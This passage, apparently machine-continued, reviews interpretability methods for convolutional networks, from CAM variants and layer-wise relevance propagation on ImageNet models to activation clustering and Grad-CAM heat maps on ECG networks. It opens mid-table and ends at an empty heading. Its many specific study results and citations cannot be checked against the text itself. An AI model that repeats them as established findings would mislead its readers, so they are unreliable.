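| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Average Drop | 74.91 | 56.59 | 39.02 |
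| | Average Increase | 4.45 | 8.80 | 16.60 |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 | Average Drop | 23.13 | 21.89 | 21.53 |
| | Average Increase | 24.05 | 24.65 | 25.70 |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | Average Drop | 85.43 | 76.11 | 72.25 |
| | Average Increase | 1.50 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | Average Drop | 23.15 | 21.22 | 22.42 |
| | Average Increase | 22.35 | 23.50 | 24.95 |

At the last layer, the choice of method makes little difference. At layer 2 of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's drop is 52 points higher than at the last layer. Relevance-CAM removes 36 of those points, so most of Grad-CAM's poor result there came from the method. In VGG-16, Relevance-CAM removes only 13 of the 62 added points.

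Agreement between the maps and the boxes drawn around the objects followed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues measured it for ResNet-50, again on 2,000 correctly classified photographs, using intersection over union (IoU), the same ratio of areas that Draelos and Carin used.

| IoU in ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Layer 2 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
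| Layer 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 already extracts class-specific features in its middle layers and that VGG-16 does so much less. However, the two layers are not at comparable depths. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, both have a 28 by 28 grid, but ResNet-50 has applied 22 successive convolutions by that point and VGG-16 only seven. Each grid cell can draw on a region at least 91 pixels wide in ResNet-50, compared with 44 in VGG-16.

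Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, give another reason to doubt the conclusion about VGG-16. They also kept half the pixels of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, but replaced the rest with a heavily blurred copy. At the same third pooling layer, the Average Drop was 72.89% for Grad-CAM and 27.32% for LayerCAM. At the second, it was 83.80% and 30.76%. So Relevance-CAM's high drop in VGG-16 doesn't show that a useful map is impossible at that depth.

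LayerCAM and Grad-CAM use the same gradients, so noise in them can't be the main reason for Grad-CAM's failure in VGG-16. Averaging is the more likely cause, although LayerCAM's removal of negative gradients may also matter. In ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM improved the result while keeping one weight per channel, which fits the view that noisy gradients do more damage in deeper networks. Neither experiment changed only one thing at a time, so how much each cause contributes remains uncertain.

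Qiu and colleagues also propose FG-CAM, which computes Grad-CAM's weighted feature maps at the last layer and passes their values back one layer at a time, using the z-plus rule, to reach a finer grid. Its Average Drop was 18.69% at the fourth pooling layer, 19.55% at the third and 19.65% at the second. A map can therefore have fine detail and score well when the class information comes from the last layer and the earlier layers provide only the grid.

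### A zebra, an elephant and a magpie

Most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object, so a map that marked the most conspicuous object, whatever class it was supposed to explain, would probably do well on Average Drop and IoU. Photographs with two kinds of object are a better test of whether a map contains information about the class.

Lee and colleagues show a photograph of a zebra and an elephant in which Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even at layer 1 of ResNet-50. The researchers argue that LRP supplies only channel weights, so the spatial pattern must come from the feature maps. If those maps contained just general edges and textures, no weighting could produce a map of only one animal.

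A cell in layer 1 can draw on about 35 pixels of the image in each direction, which may be enough to detect stripes. A channel that responds to stripes provides useful evidence for the zebra class because it separates a zebra from an elephant, but it isn't specific to that class because it would also respond to a striped shirt.

A photograph of a magpie on a bar shows the limits of the shallow map. At layers 3 and 4, the map for "magpie" marked only the bird. At layer 2 it began to include the bar, and at layer 1 it marked both clearly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network associates magpies with branches because the birds often sit on them in ImageNet. The shallow map may instead mark any object with strong edges, and this example doesn't show which explanation is right.

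### Why a map may ignore the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises a more basic objection to the z-plus rule. The rule multiplies relevance by a matrix of non-negative fractions at every layer. Under fairly general conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix that gives the same pattern for any starting relevance, so the last layers, which decide between the classes, can change only the overall strength of the map.

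A network with two units in every layer shows the effect. Suppose that at each step back, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the preceding layer and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

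| Steps back | Shares for "cat" (%) | Shares for "dog" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 |
| 1 | 70 and 30 | 40 and 60 |
| 2 | 61 and 39 | 52 and 48 |
| 3 | 58.3 and 41.7 | 55.6 and 44.4 |
| 10 | 57.1 and 42.9 | 57.1 and 42.9 |

Each step shrinks the difference between the classes to 30% of its previous size. Real convolutional layers connect each cell only to its neighbours, so the patterns converge more slowly across the image than in fully connected layers. The basic LRP rule avoids this convergence because its fractions can be negative. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input.

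Sixt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured the structural similarity between each map for the correct class and one for a random class, where 1 means identical. The z-plus rule scored very close to 1, while methods without the problem scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable.

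Relevance-CAM's contrastive start doesn't fully solve this problem. In the two-unit network, subtracting the "dog" shares from the "cat" shares leaves 2.7 and −2.7 after three steps, but only about 0.0006 and −0.0006 after ten. Rescaling the map makes this small remainder visible, so maps for different classes look different, but Sixt and colleagues maintain that the underlying loss of information remains. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a related contrastive method gave nearly unrelated maps for the most and least probable classes. This shows that a contrastive start restores sensitivity to the class, but not that the resulting map is faithful.

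The objection matters most at shallow layers, because relevance passes through more steps to reach them. If it holds for Relevance-CAM, the channel weights for different classes should become more alike, apart from their scale, towards the start of the network. Lee and colleagues did not report that comparison.

A similar question applies to LayerCAM, because it uses only positive gradients. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) changed Grad-CAM to sum absolute values. The maps from early layers of VGG-16 became sharp and showed recognizable objects, but the correlation between the maps for the most and least probable classes rose to between 0.94 and 0.99 at those layers. At the last layer it was 0.69, compared with 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM. For LRP, the corresponding correlation was 0.99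 with only positive contributions and 0.59 with the basic rule.

The result from Khakzar and colleagues doesn't directly apply to LayerCAM, which appeared a year later and keeps a separate gradient for each cell. When they used the positive treatment on individual gradients without averaging them, the correlation ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. LayerCAM may therefore retain a fair amount of class information, but a sharp outline at a shallow layer isn't evidence that it does.

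Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, partly defend z-plus maps. They argue that the maps show the information in the input that the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for parts of the input. A unit is active when the input resembles its weights, so adding up the weights of active units while removing negative terms tends to rebuild the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, the result approximates the input image.

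This explains why the maps look clear and why they depend so little on the trained weights. It also implies an important limitation for a class map, since a picture of the information in use can't by itself show which parts favoured "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this may do little harm in some applications, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the image has no competing object.

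### What a channel detects

Even an accurate class map doesn't show which property of the marked region the network used. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, address this by explaining one channel at a time. They run LRP back to a chosen layer, set the relevance of all channels but one to zero, and continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where that channel mattered. Its values add up to the channel's share of the explanation, because the remaining steps conserve relevance.

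To find out what the channel detects, they collect the images in which it had the highest relevance for a class. The images that activate it most can be misleading, since a channel may be active without affecting the decision. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary LRP map highlighted mainly the head. The maps for single channels also highlighted the dots on the body, which were the most relevant feature.

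In a second example, several channels in a late layer of VGG-16 responded to buttons in similar places. For the class "remote control", channels that detected round buttons had positive relevance and one that detected keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The channels looked redundant from their activations, but their relevance showed that the network used them to tell the two classes apart.

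Achtibat and colleagues tested concept relevance propagation on people without special training in AI. They trained two networks, only one of them to rely on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each explanation method had 25 participants. With concept relevance propagation, participants recognized the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations from concept relevance propagation as the least clear.

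This is good evidence that example images help people recognize a known flaw, but weaker evidence that they help people find an unknown one, because the question told participants what to look for. The method also has the weaknesses of whichever LRP rule it uses. In addition, a channel doesn't always stand for one thing; one channel in VGG-16 responded to watermarks in photographs of several classes, but also to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

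### Choosing a layer or combining several

Singh, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) write in *Integrative CAM* that users of CAM methods mostly choose the layer by trial and error. Their method instead scores each layer for a given image, using the layer's activations and gradients across several copies of the image with added noise and missing pixels. It keeps the highest-scoring layers that together make up 95% of the total score, and weights their maps by score. This avoids LayerCAM's plain average, in which an uninformative layer counts as much as an informative one. However, a high score means that a layer has large activations and gradients, not necessarily that it separates the classes.

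Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether combining maps from different layers helps. They weighted the maps by depth, by how well a linear classifier performed on each layer, or with simpler schemes. The table gives Pointing Game results for difficult photographs, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present. "Gradient × activation" is the formula HiResCAM uses.

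| Hits (%) | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Combining layers improved gradient × activation by two or three points. For Grad-CAM, it made almost no difference in ResNet-50 and lowered the score by six points in VGG-16. The gains are small, and Rebuffi and colleagues picked the best of several weighting schemes, so the results don't establish one scheme that would work for a new network. Comparing the maps for two different classes at the same layer of a new network is a first check that takes little compute. If the maps are almost identical, that layer's map doesn't explain why the network chose one class over the other, even if it closely follows the object's outline.

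## Heart traces divided into segments by a network's hidden layers

Boubekki and colleagues grouped the points of a heart trace into time-localized clusters by their hidden activations, without reference to a class. They compared these clusters with the waves of the heartbeat, with diagnoses, and with a nonstandard form of Grad-CAM.

### From three hidden layers to a coloured trace

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations*, first applied the method to photographs. They describe it as an explanation of the encoder, meaning all the layers before the final classifier, and not of the prediction. The version for heart traces uses the network design of Ribeiro and colleagues, with its residual blocks (groups of convolutional layers that add their input back to their output). It has seven steps:

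1. Run the recording through the network and keep the outputs of the last three blocks. Each output is a table with one row per time point and one column per channel.
2. Stretch the two shorter tables to the length of the longest by linear interpolation.
3. Divide each row by its length as a vector, the square root of its summed squares, so that rows with large activations don't dominate.
4. Multiply each table by a fixed weight that depends on the size of the block.
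5. Join the tables side by side, which gives each time point one long row.
6. Sort the rows into K = 20 clusters with k-means.
7. Colour each time point by its cluster and compute how uncertain the assignment is.

K-means starts with 20 centres, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Boubekki and colleagues usually fitted the centres to 500 recordings at once, so a colour has the same meaning in every trace.

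*CODE-II* describes a closely related network whose last three blocks produce 256, 64 and 16 time points, with 196, 256 and 320 channels. With these sizes, each time point has a row of 772 numbers, one per channel. At 400 samples per second, the rows are 40 milliseconds apart, but the last block's values are interpolated between points 640 milliseconds apart.

In step 4, Boubekki and colleagues weight each block by dividing its table by 1 + dᵢ, where dᵢ is the block's number of time points. The version for photographs uses the number of channels instead. With the sizes in *CODE-II*, using time points gives the last block 15 times the weight of the earliest of the three, so coarse information would dominate. Using channels gives the earliest block 1.6 times the weight of the last. The published clusters separate parts of a single T wave, which fits the channel formula better, unless the network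 had a finer grid.

### Uncertainty about the cluster

K-means by itself gives only the nearest centre. To measure uncertainty, Boubekki and colleagues use a softmax to convert the distances to all 20 centres into probabilities, with nearer centres getting higher ones. They then take the entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

If one cluster gets 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A 50/50 split gives 1 bit, and an equal split among all 20 clusters gives the maximum of 4.32 bits. The trace shows low entropy in strong colours and high entropy in faint ones.

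A faint stretch may contain activations unlike any of the cluster centres, or activations halfway between two clusters that represent nearly the same thing. If k-means split one T-wave cluster into two almost identical halves, many assignments that were certain would become 50/50 without any change in the network. The entropy therefore depends on the clustering as well as the network.

Its scale is also arbitrary. Scaling up the distances before the softmax makes every assignment look more certain, and Boubekki and colleagues give no scaling factor. The divisions in steps 3 and 4 make all the distances small. With the layer sizes in *CODE-II* and no scaling, every cluster would get a probability close to 5%, so only differences in entropy between time points would be meaningful.

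### Which parts of the heartbeat the clusters follow

The main tests use PTB-XL, a public collection of ten-second, 12-lead recordings, each annotated by up to two cardiologists. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues introduced it in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2020), and its current version has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. The network predicts five labels: normal, myocardial infarction (heart attack), ST/T change, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). A recording can have several labels. Boubekki and colleagues trained the network on nine tenths of the recordings and studied its clusters on the remaining 2,198.

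They compared the clusters with the key points of each heartbeat, such as the start of the T wave, and with the share of each recording that a cluster covers when the network predicts a given label.

| Cluster | Where it occurs | Relation to the predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Onset of the T wave | Normal |
| 17 | Peak of the T wave | Normal |
| 18 | Offset of the T wave | Normal |
| 19 | Between beats (78% of its segments) | Normal |
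| 20 | Between beats (94%) | Normal |
| 8 | Between beats (84%) | Correlates with some labels |
| 11 | Between beats (68%) | Weak, with one label |

Clusters 12 to 20 are all associated with normal recordings and divide the heartbeat finely. The clusters associated with abnormal recordings divide it more coarsely, with some covering the QRS complex and others the rest of the signal. Boubekki and colleagues think this makes clinical sense, since a stable trace allows finer segments. But k-means also places more centres where it has more data, so the finer division may simply reflect the number of normal recordings. According to *ECG-image-database*, normal is the most common label in PTB-XL, with 9,514 recordings.

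Most of the correlations with labels were statistically significant, but with 2,198 recordings, even a correlation of about 0.04 reaches the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The segments' match with the waves is clearer, and the network never received the waves' positions during training. This match is still limited evidence about diagnosis, because a QRS complex and a flat baseline also look different in the raw signal.

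One likely reason that clusters between beats correlate with diagnoses is that a slow heart spends more of the recording between beats. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) found a similar hidden feature in a transformer, a different type of network, trained on heart traces. It was active on the baseline between beats, and its strength separated recordings with an abnormally slow rhythm from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98.

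Boubekki and colleagues also show one recording for each label. The confident clusters lie mostly around the QRS complex and early ST segment in the infarction example, and around the T wave in the ST/T change example. In the conduction example, the clusters around the QRS complex are fragmented and uncertain. The researchers attribute this to the label combining different disorders, including blocks in the left and right branches of the heart's conduction system. This explanation is plausible, but a single recording cannot confirm it.

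### How much of the diagnosis survives in the proportions

If the clusters capture what the network uses, their proportions should be enough to predict the labels. Boubekki and colleagues tested this with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They gave one forest only the proportion of each recording that falls in each of the 20 clusters, and gave another the raw signal.

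| Agreement with the true labels | Network | Forest on cluster proportions | Forest on raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Recall (share of true cases found) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Twenty proportions therefore carry nearly as much information about the labels as the network's own output, even though they ignore the order of the segments and which leads they came from. This does not show that the network itself uses such proportions, although Boubekki and colleagues suggest that its classifier uses similar information.

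The raw-signal forest is a weak baseline. Beats fall at different times in each recording, so the value at a fixed time point is of little use to a forest. Based on the label counts in *ECG-image-database*, about a quarter of the yes-or-no answers in PTB-XL are yes. A model that always answered no would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.75, only slightly below the forest's 0.77.

The reported AUROCs probably compare the models' decisions at one cut-off and give little information about how well the models rank patients. One can estimate how often each model correctly answered no from the accuracy, the recall and that share of positive answers. Averaging this rate with the recall gives about 0.80 for the network, 0.78 for the cluster forest and 0.57 for the raw-signal forest, all within about 0.01 of the reported AUROCs. An AUROC equals this average when it is computed from yes-or-no answers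 instead of continuous scores.

The cluster forest also had an advantage over the network, because Boubekki and colleagues trained and tested it by cross-validation within the 2,198 test recordings, so it learned from labels in the same part of the collection it was tested on. In a further test, they trained a cluster forest to predict the network's answers instead of the true labels. It agreed with 93% of the network's answers but missed a quarter of the labels the network had assigned.

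Lancia and Spitoni (2024), in *Constructing Interpretable Prediction Models with 1D DNNs*, had built a similar simple predictor from visible wave shapes. They clustered the stretches of signal that saliency maps marked as relevant, measured how closely each recording matched the typical shape of each cluster, and used these scores in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The regression predicted about as accurately as their convolutional network. A doctor can look at these shapes directly, but can interpret a cluster of hidden activations only through the traces on which it appears.

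### Cluster certainty beside Grad-CAM

Boubekki and colleagues averaged cluster certainty and Grad-CAM heat over each part of the heartbeat, separately for each predicted label. For every label except conduction disturbance, cluster certainty was higher around the QRS complex than elsewhere. It was fairly high throughout normal recordings but dropped outside the QRS complex in abnormal ones. By contrast, for every label except infarction and conduction disturbance, some parts outside the QRS complex were more important than the complex itself according to Grad-CAM.

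The two measures can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose someone swapped the network's final weights for infarction and hypertrophy but kept its hidden layers. The clusters and entropy values would stay the same, because they are computed without the final layer, but Grad-CAM's map for infarction would become its former map for hypertrophy. The certainty values differ between labels only because Boubekki and colleagues averaged them over different groups of recordings.

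A QRS complex is sharp and appears in almost every beat, so a network can represent it consistently. But if it looks the same in beats with and without an ST/T change, it doesn't help distinguish them. An ST segment may lie halfway between two clusters, with an entropy of 1 bit, and still determine the prediction.

The comparison cannot show which method explains the network better, because it uses an unusual form of Grad-CAM. Boubekki and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer, where, on photographs, it loses much of its ability to separate classes. In the network of Ribeiro and colleagues, a cell in that layer takes input from only half of a short QRS complex. Boubekki and colleagues also took the maximum over the channels, whereas the standard method sums them.

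Boubekki and colleagues then took the logarithm of the map, standardized it and passed it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is as large as one from 0.1 to 1, so weak areas move closer to strong ones. They observe that Grad-CAM tends to give more uniform maps than the clusters, but the choice of layer and the rescaling could both contribute to this. They rescaled the certainty values in the same way, which makes the pictures look alike even though the two quantities measure different things.

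Grad-CAM in its usual form, computed at the last layer, would have been too coarse to separate the QRS complex from the T wave. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position in the feature map, would have been a closer comparison if computed on the same three blocks as the clusters.

### Three misclassified traces

Boubekki and colleagues reviewed three recordings in which the network contradicted the label.

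The first was labelled normal, but the network gave ST/T change a probability of 99.7%, and the cluster forest made the same prediction. The full recording showed abnormal Q waves (the initial downstroke of the QRS complex) in the chest leads and flattened and inverted T waves. Boubekki and colleagues concluded that the patient had had a heart attack and that the label was wrong. *ECG-image-database* reports that human validators had checked the labels in two tenths of PTB-XL, including the one used for testing here, so they missed this error. The network was only partly right, however, because it gave infarction a probability of 0.0%.

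In the second recording, also labelled normal, the network gave infarction a 99.9% probability, while the forest predicted normal. The review again found abnormal Q waves, and more extreme T-wave inversion that could indicate a current lack of blood supply. Clusters linked to infarction covered the QRS complexes, and clusters linked to normal recordings covered most of the rest. A QRS complex takes up only about an eighth of a beat at 75 beats a minute, so a forest that uses only the clusters' proportions can easily give a brief sign too little weight. The network evidently did not base its prediction on proportions alone.

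The third recording was labelled conduction disturbance, but the network gave the normal class a probability of 99.9%, and the forest also predicted normal. Three beats in the ten seconds were ventricular ectopic beats, which start in the lower chambers instead of following the normal route. The method coloured them as part of a cluster linked to conduction disturbance, so the hidden layers represented these beats differently from the others, although the final prediction was still normal. Boubekki and colleagues attribute the mismatch to giving one label to a whole recording when most of its beats are normal.

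The third trace is the best argument for an explanation that does not start from the predicted class. A map of the evidence for "normal" would not be expected to mark an abnormal beat, but the clusters can show it whatever the network predicts. However, Boubekki and colleagues selected all three examples. They did not count how often the colours reveal a wrong label or draw attention to something harmless, and they did not compare doctors' readings of traces with and without the colours.

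### The number of clusters and the size of the sample

The forest's predictions do not depend critically on using 20 clusters. Boubekki and colleagues repeated the test with other numbers of clusters, again fitting them on 500 recordings.

| Number of clusters | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
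| 100 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The number of recordings mattered even less. With 20 clusters fitted on between 50 and 2,198 recordings, accuracy stayed at 0.87 and AUROC at 0.76 or 0.77.

Two clusterings can place their boundaries differently and still carry the same information, so the pictures may vary even when the predictions are stable. K-means results depend on the random starting centres. The study of photographs acknowledges this but reports little variation between runs. For heart traces, Boubekki and colleagues did not compare the boundaries from different runs.

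Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, measured this kind of stability for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Duan trained them on six heart-trace models with three random seeds each. The similarity between matched features from different seeds averaged only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Yet the spaces that the selected features span overlapped by 0.70 to 0.78, so much of the information stayed the same even though the individual features changed from run to run. If k-means behaves similarly, readers should not attach much meaning to a cluster until it reappears in a second run.

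### A network that estimates age

Doctors have established signs for diagnosing heart disease from a heart trace but not for estimating a patient's age, so a description of the hidden layers might reveal something new. Boubekki and colleagues applied the same method to a published network that estimates age with an average error of 8.7 years. They used 5,779 recordings held out from CODE-15%, a public set of 345,779 recordings from the Brazilian telehealth service.

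Two of the 20 clusters covered only the zeros that pad short recordings. In patients whom the network judged to be very young, clusters 3 and 4 together covered almost the whole trace, one covering the beats and the other the rest. Both had nearly disappeared by a predicted age of 40. Another group of clusters covered up to 60% of the trace at a predicted age of around 35 and then declined. The group most typical of old age covered more than 30% of the trace after a predicted age of 60.

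In two patients in their thirties, the clusters followed the network's age estimate rather than the true age. The network estimated that a 36-year-old was 23, and that patient's trace contained clusters 3 and 4. For a 35-year-old whose age it estimated as 57, the end of the QRS complex fell in a cluster associated with older patients. A cardiologist could examine the end of the QRS complex as a possible sign of age, but the example does not show that it caused the high estimate.

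Certainty fell as the predicted age rose, and fell fastest for the QRS complex. Boubekki and colleagues relate this partly to the number of patients in each age group, but they contradict themselves about the data, describing it in one place as weighted towards very young patients and in another as underrepresenting younger patients. They left Grad-CAM out of this part because its results for age were inconsistent.

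### Adding classes and interventions

Boubekki and colleagues did not test whether changing a trace would change the prediction. So when a cluster correlates with a diagnosis, the network may be using that segment, or the segment may just tend to occur in the same patients.

Duan and colleagues changed their model's hidden features but not its input signal. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the last layer of their heart-trace transformer, and separate linear predictors on the same layer. For each predictor, they picked the feature that contributed most to the score and set it to zero in 80 recordings with confident positive predictions. The score for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62, and the score for a wide QRS complex by 0.40. Turning off a random feature of similar strength or a feature for atrial fibrillation did not change the scores.

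Part of this result follows from the design, because removing the largest contribution from a linear score must lower it, and Duan and colleagues chose the atrial fibrillation feature because the predictor ignores it. The comparison with the random feature is more informative, since it shows that the effect is specific. A similar test for the time-localized clusters could replace the activations in one segment with those of a normal cluster and measure how the network's score changes.

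In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) added class information to the clusters, so far only for images. They compute a class activation map at the last layer, stretch it to the finer grid of the clusters and average it within each segment. If a segment covers three cells with class values of 6, 2 and 1, each cell gets a value of 3. The method needs no gradients, but it hides differences within a segment.

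They also predicted classes by counting clusters fitted separately for each class. On photographs of 200 bird species, this reached 75.2% accuracy with clusters from the last block alone and 52.8% with clusters from the last three, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Shallower blocks give a more detailed map but dilute the information about the class. The heart-trace method also uses three blocks, but unlike simple counting, its forest can learn to disregard uninformative clusters.

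In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) object to stretching the cluster map back over the signal, because the input that puts a cell in its cluster may lie elsewhere in the cell's receptive field. Their method also clusters time points across several layers, but then uses gradients to find the input values that put each time point in its cluster. It sets the number of clusters automatically and measures how much each cluster affects each class.

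They tested CENDRe on artificial signals with planted squares, triangles and half-circles, using three types of convolutional network. They compared it with ECLAD-ts, which stretches its cluster maps much as Boubekki and colleagues do. ECLAD-ts matched the planted shapes better, scoring 0.74 against 0.65 for CENDRe. On a second measure, of whether the clusters rated as important are the ones that match planted shapes, CENDRe scored 0.79 and ECLAD-ts 0.56.

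Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only parts of the shapes, such as the corners of a square, and that CENDRe marked those parts while ECLAD-ts covered the whole shape. CENDRe would then be more faithful to the networks despite matching the shapes less well, but the location of a shape does not show which part of it a network used.

CENDRe was also applied to ECG200, a set of single heartbeats recorded from one lead, each either normal or showing an infarction. It found four clusters, which divided the beat into consecutive segments. The two most important clusters covered the main downward deflection and the plateau after it, and affected the classes in opposite directions.

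## Heat maps checked against the signs of heart disease

A heat map refers to one diagnosis, unlike clusters of hidden activations, so a reader can compare it with the sign cardiologists use for that diagnosis. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome suits this comparison because its main sign is visible and local. An extra pathway between the upper and lower chambers lets the current bypass the node that normally delays it, so part of the lower chambers activates early. This shortens the PR interval, widens the QRS complex and gives it a slurred start, called the delta wave.

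### Locating the pathway in a simulated heart

Up to 0.5% of people have Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway in the heart can cause dangerously fast rhythms. Doctors treat it by destroying the pathway through a catheter, and about 6% of these procedures fail. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues trained networks to predict the pathway's location from an electrocardiogram, to help doctors plan the procedure.

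Their data were 8,842 simulated 12-lead recordings, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart and torso. Each simulation put the pathway in a different place, and the network had to choose which of 24 regions contained it. Every recording came from a heart with the syndrome, so the presence of a delta wave could not help the network choose, but the wave's shape and direction in each lead could. Doctors' decision trees for locating the pathway use the same features; one starts with whether the delta wave points up or down in leads I and V1.

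The networks received only 200 milliseconds of each recording, covering the QRS complex. The P wave lay outside this window, so no heat map could mark the whole PR interval. An early QRS complex starts earlier in the window, but the networks keep little information about position because they average their last feature maps over time.

The best network chose the right region for 95.5% of the test recordings. Ragonesi and colleagues also compared a network with two decision trees, using the coarser regions that each tree distinguishes. The network was right every time, while the trees were right 76% and 72% of the time. However, only the network had been trained on the same simulated heart. The result is weak evidence of accuracy in patients, whose hearts differ in shape and position.

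### How a heat map loses the leads

Ragonesi and colleagues tried three ways of arranging the 12 leads. Each network had three convolutional layers and a global average pooling head.

| Input | Filters | Grad-CAM values per recording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 channels of 200 time points | One-dimensional | 200 | 95.48% |
| One image of 200 by 12 points | Two-dimensional | 2,400 | 95.03% |
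| One series of 2,400 points, lead after lead | One-dimensional, stride above 1 | Fewer than 2,400 | 91.98% |

When the leads enter as channels, as in the network of Ribeiro and colleagues, the network can use differences between leads that its Grad-CAM heat map cannot show. Each first-layer filter takes a weighted sum of the leads. Suppose a filter covers one time point and has a weight of 1 for both V1 and V2. Voltages of 3 in V1 and 0 in V2 give 3, and so do voltages of 0 and 3. A second filter with weights of 1 and −1 gives 3 in the first case and −3 in the second, so the network can still tell the leads apart by combining the two filters' outputs. But each output has only one cell for that moment, and Grad-CAM adds their weighted values into a single number.

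Two-dimensional filters slide across the leads as well as along time. With a stride of 1 and padding at the edges, the last feature maps keep one column for each lead, so Grad-CAM gives a separate value for each lead at each millisecond. The change lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A cell in the V2 column still combines V2 with other leads. If the filters in all three layers were three columns wide, each cell would draw on up to seven leads, and wider filters would draw on more. Ragonesi and colleagues acknowledge that other leads may influence the values for any one lead. Relevance propagation and methods that follow the gradient back to the input give every lead its own values, however the network arranges the recording.

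### What the maps marked

Ragonesi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM on the network with two-dimensional filters. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient back to the input but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Its maps show fine detail but aren't specific to a class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these maps point by point with those from Grad-CAM.

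Grad-CAM highlighted broad areas across several leads, mostly within the QRS complex. Guided backpropagation marked similar times in fewer leads, and Guided Grad-CAM marked the smallest areas. For pathways in the right ventricle, the heat was concentrated in V1 and V2, while aVL and aVF were more prominent for those in the left ventricle. In one example, the maps marked the delta wave and, separately, the later moment when the heart's normal conduction system took over.

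The evidence for this match is one expert's visual inspection. The expert had generated the simulated data and looked only at recordings that the network had classified correctly. Ragonesi and colleagues give no overlap score for any of the three methods, so it's unclear from their study which one matched the delta wave best. Heat could easily fall within the QRS complex by chance, because even a normal complex fills 40% to 50% of the window and the syndrome makes it wider. The small areas in Guided Grad-CAM are also weak evidence of precision, because their fine detail comes from the part of the method that isn't specific to a class.

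The study measures each lead's share of the total heat in Guided Grad-CAM. V2 ranked first for both chambers, followed by V1, aVL and aVF in varying order, and lead I came last. Earlier work on the same simulated recordings had found that V2 changed most when the pathway moved, which supports its high rank. But both results come from one heart, and Ragonesi and colleagues warn that its orientation and the position of the electrodes may have favoured V2.

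The order of the leads in the image may also have affected the ranking. In the usual order (I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, then V1 to V6), the four highest-ranked leads occupy the four middle columns, and lead I is at the edge. If the image followed this order, the filters covered the middle columns from more positions than the edges, which tends to give the middle more heat. Retraining the network with the columns in a different order would show how large this effect is.

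*WaSP-ECG* describes saliency maps that were plausible but not faithful. They appeared to show a network using the ST segment to detect a lack of blood supply to the heart, as a cardiologist would. The network's developers later discovered that it did not rely on features known to relate to the diagnosis.

### Overlap with experts' markings

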